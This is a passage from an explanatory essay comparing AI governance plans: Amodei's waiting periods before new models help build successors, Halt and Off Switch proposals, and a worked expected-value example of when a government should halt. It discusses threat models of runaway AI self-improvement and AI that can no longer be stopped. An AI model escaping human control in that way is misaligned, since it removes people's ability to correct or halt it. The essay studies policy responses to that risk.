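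Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the proposed rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government or licensed outside testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
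- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. This wait would set a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement. If building each system required the full help of the previous one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six new systems a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

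The limit has a gap, because older models could keep improving AI during the wait. They might do this nearly as well as the new model, in which case the delay would achieve little. The delay would matter most when a new model was far better at AI research than its predecessor, which is also when the danger of runaway progress is greatest.

Anthropic is starting with a much shorter wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

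In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days, and the waits that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who must stop rather than just slow down because they don't know where the edge is.

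This is another form of the standard reply to Popper, and it is strong if people get no warning before the edge. If they do get warnings, driving more slowly gives them longer to react. Amodei is relying on the proposed tests and evaluators to provide these warnings.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He doubts it will be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's best standards far too low.

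Competition explains part of the difference between 14 days and 60 days. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. The effect of one company stopping alone is less clear, because its rivals might continue and reach the same point a few months later.

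Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed date even if researchers still don't understand the new model, whereas a Halt lasts until they do, even if that takes decades. His capability thresholds partly make up for the fixed date, since they could block a model until its safeguards improved. No stage of his plan amounts to final success, because he thinks people can make the risks very small but never zero. But he also calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he shares Ord's hope that the danger will later decline.

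### If the event never comes, or comes early

The plans also differ in what they would cost if their authors were wrong about the future.

| Plan | If no decisive event ever comes | If it comes early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | The world gives up many benefits of AI, perhaps for decades, and has to live with a powerful inspection system | The plan works only if countries have already built the Off Switch |
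| Plan A | Governments bear the cost of inspections and delay to prevent a race that was less dangerous than it seemed | The deal may arrive too late |
| Viatopia | Most of the preparations are useful anyway | Nobody has yet turned the idea into a detailed programme |
| Amodei's checks | Companies lose some research time with each model | One company has a 14-day wait, and the longer one still needs a law |

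Plan A's dates already look late, since several of its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. A deal signed in 2029 might come after the event it was supposed to prevent. However, the dates are part of the story, and the authors want governments to act soon because they don't know how much time is left.

A Halt has a further problem if the event never comes. After 20 years without a disaster, its supporters could say that it had worked and its opponents that there had never been any danger, and both claims would fit the evidence. If governments had to renew the Halt every few years, its supporters would at least have to make their case again each time, but a failure to renew could end it at a dangerous moment.

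### Challenges with different deadlines

MacAskill and Moorhouse take a mixed view of end states. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue against the common belief that everything depends on alignment. On that view, people either fail to align superintelligence and lose control forever, or they align it and it solves all their other problems.

They list many other challenges that rapid progress could bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, ways for small groups to seize power, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of space, and damage to people's ability to find out what is true. They also expect some problems that nobody has thought of yet.

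Some of these challenges can wait for help from an aligned superintelligence, but others cannot. A new biological weapon might appear before superintelligence does. Early decisions about space or digital minds could set precedents that are hard to change. Some remedies also take a long time to prepare. If technology advanced at ten times its usual speed, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would be ready only after the equivalent of 50 years of technological change.

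Other opportunities disappear once people learn who is likely to win. Suppose two countries compete for control of resources worth 100 units, and the winner will take everything. If each country thinks it has a 50 percent chance, each expects 50 units and loses nothing on average by agreeing to share equally. If one of them later becomes 90 percent sure of winning, it expects 90 units and would have to give up 40 to accept the same deal. Both countries might therefore accept an agreement in 2026 that one of them would reject in 2028, even if no AI had taken over anything by then.

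This makes the choice between an end state and an open process less stark. A government could treat the ownership of space as a problem with an early deadline and deal with AI in schools one reform at a time. It would have to sort the problems correctly, and delaying an urgent one would be a worse mistake than rushing one that could wait. Waiting too long to agree on space might leave one country with most of it, whereas hurrying a school reform wastes money.

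### At what probability should a planner change course?

An example shows how much the choice of plan depends on the chance of a decisive event. Suppose a government must choose between joining a worldwide halt now and letting development continue with repeated checks. It doesn't know whether continued development would soon produce an AI whose failure nobody could reverse. The table gives each outcome an invented score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

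| Plan | Such an AI would come | It would not come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | 60 | 70 |
| Continue with checks | 20 | 90 |

Let p be the probability that such an AI would come. The expected scores are

halt: 60p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 10p

continue: 20p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 70p.

The two options have equal expected scores when p is one third. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent should continue, because continuing has an expected score of 76 and halting has 68. A government that puts it at 50 percent should halt, because halting has an expected score of 65 and continuing has 55.

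In general, if the halt is better by a when the event would come and worse by b when it would not, the government should switch at

p = b ÷ (a + b).

Here a is 40 and b is 20. If counting the loss of humanity's entire future raises a to 4,000, the government should halt even if the chance is only about 0.5 percent. This resembles Tarsney's problem of letting remote possibilities decide. But a halt could also lead to a permanent loss, for instance if its inspectors became a world police force that nobody could remove. If that danger raised b to 2,000, the switching point would return to one third, so counting permanent losses on only one side would greatly skew the answer.

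Barnett and Scher's distinction between an Off Switch and a Halt suggests a third plan, in which the government lets development continue, helps to build an Off Switch, and uses it only if there is a warning. Suppose this lowers the score by 3 points, to 87, if the event would not come. If the event would come, the score is 60 with a timely warning and 20 without one, which averages 50 if the chance of a timely warning is 75 percent. This plan is better than both others when p is between about 9 and 63 percent, so people with very different forecasts could support it.

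Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a similar exercise for economic policy. 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organizations met in Washington in July 2026, mapped two very different futures, and looked for actions that would be worth taking in 2026 in either case.

The Off Switch plan depends heavily on a timely warning. If the chance of one were only 10 percent, the plan would not be the best of the three for any value of p. With these figures, the chance has to be above 15 percent for the Off Switch to be worthwhile at all. Officials would also have to understand the warning and act on it.
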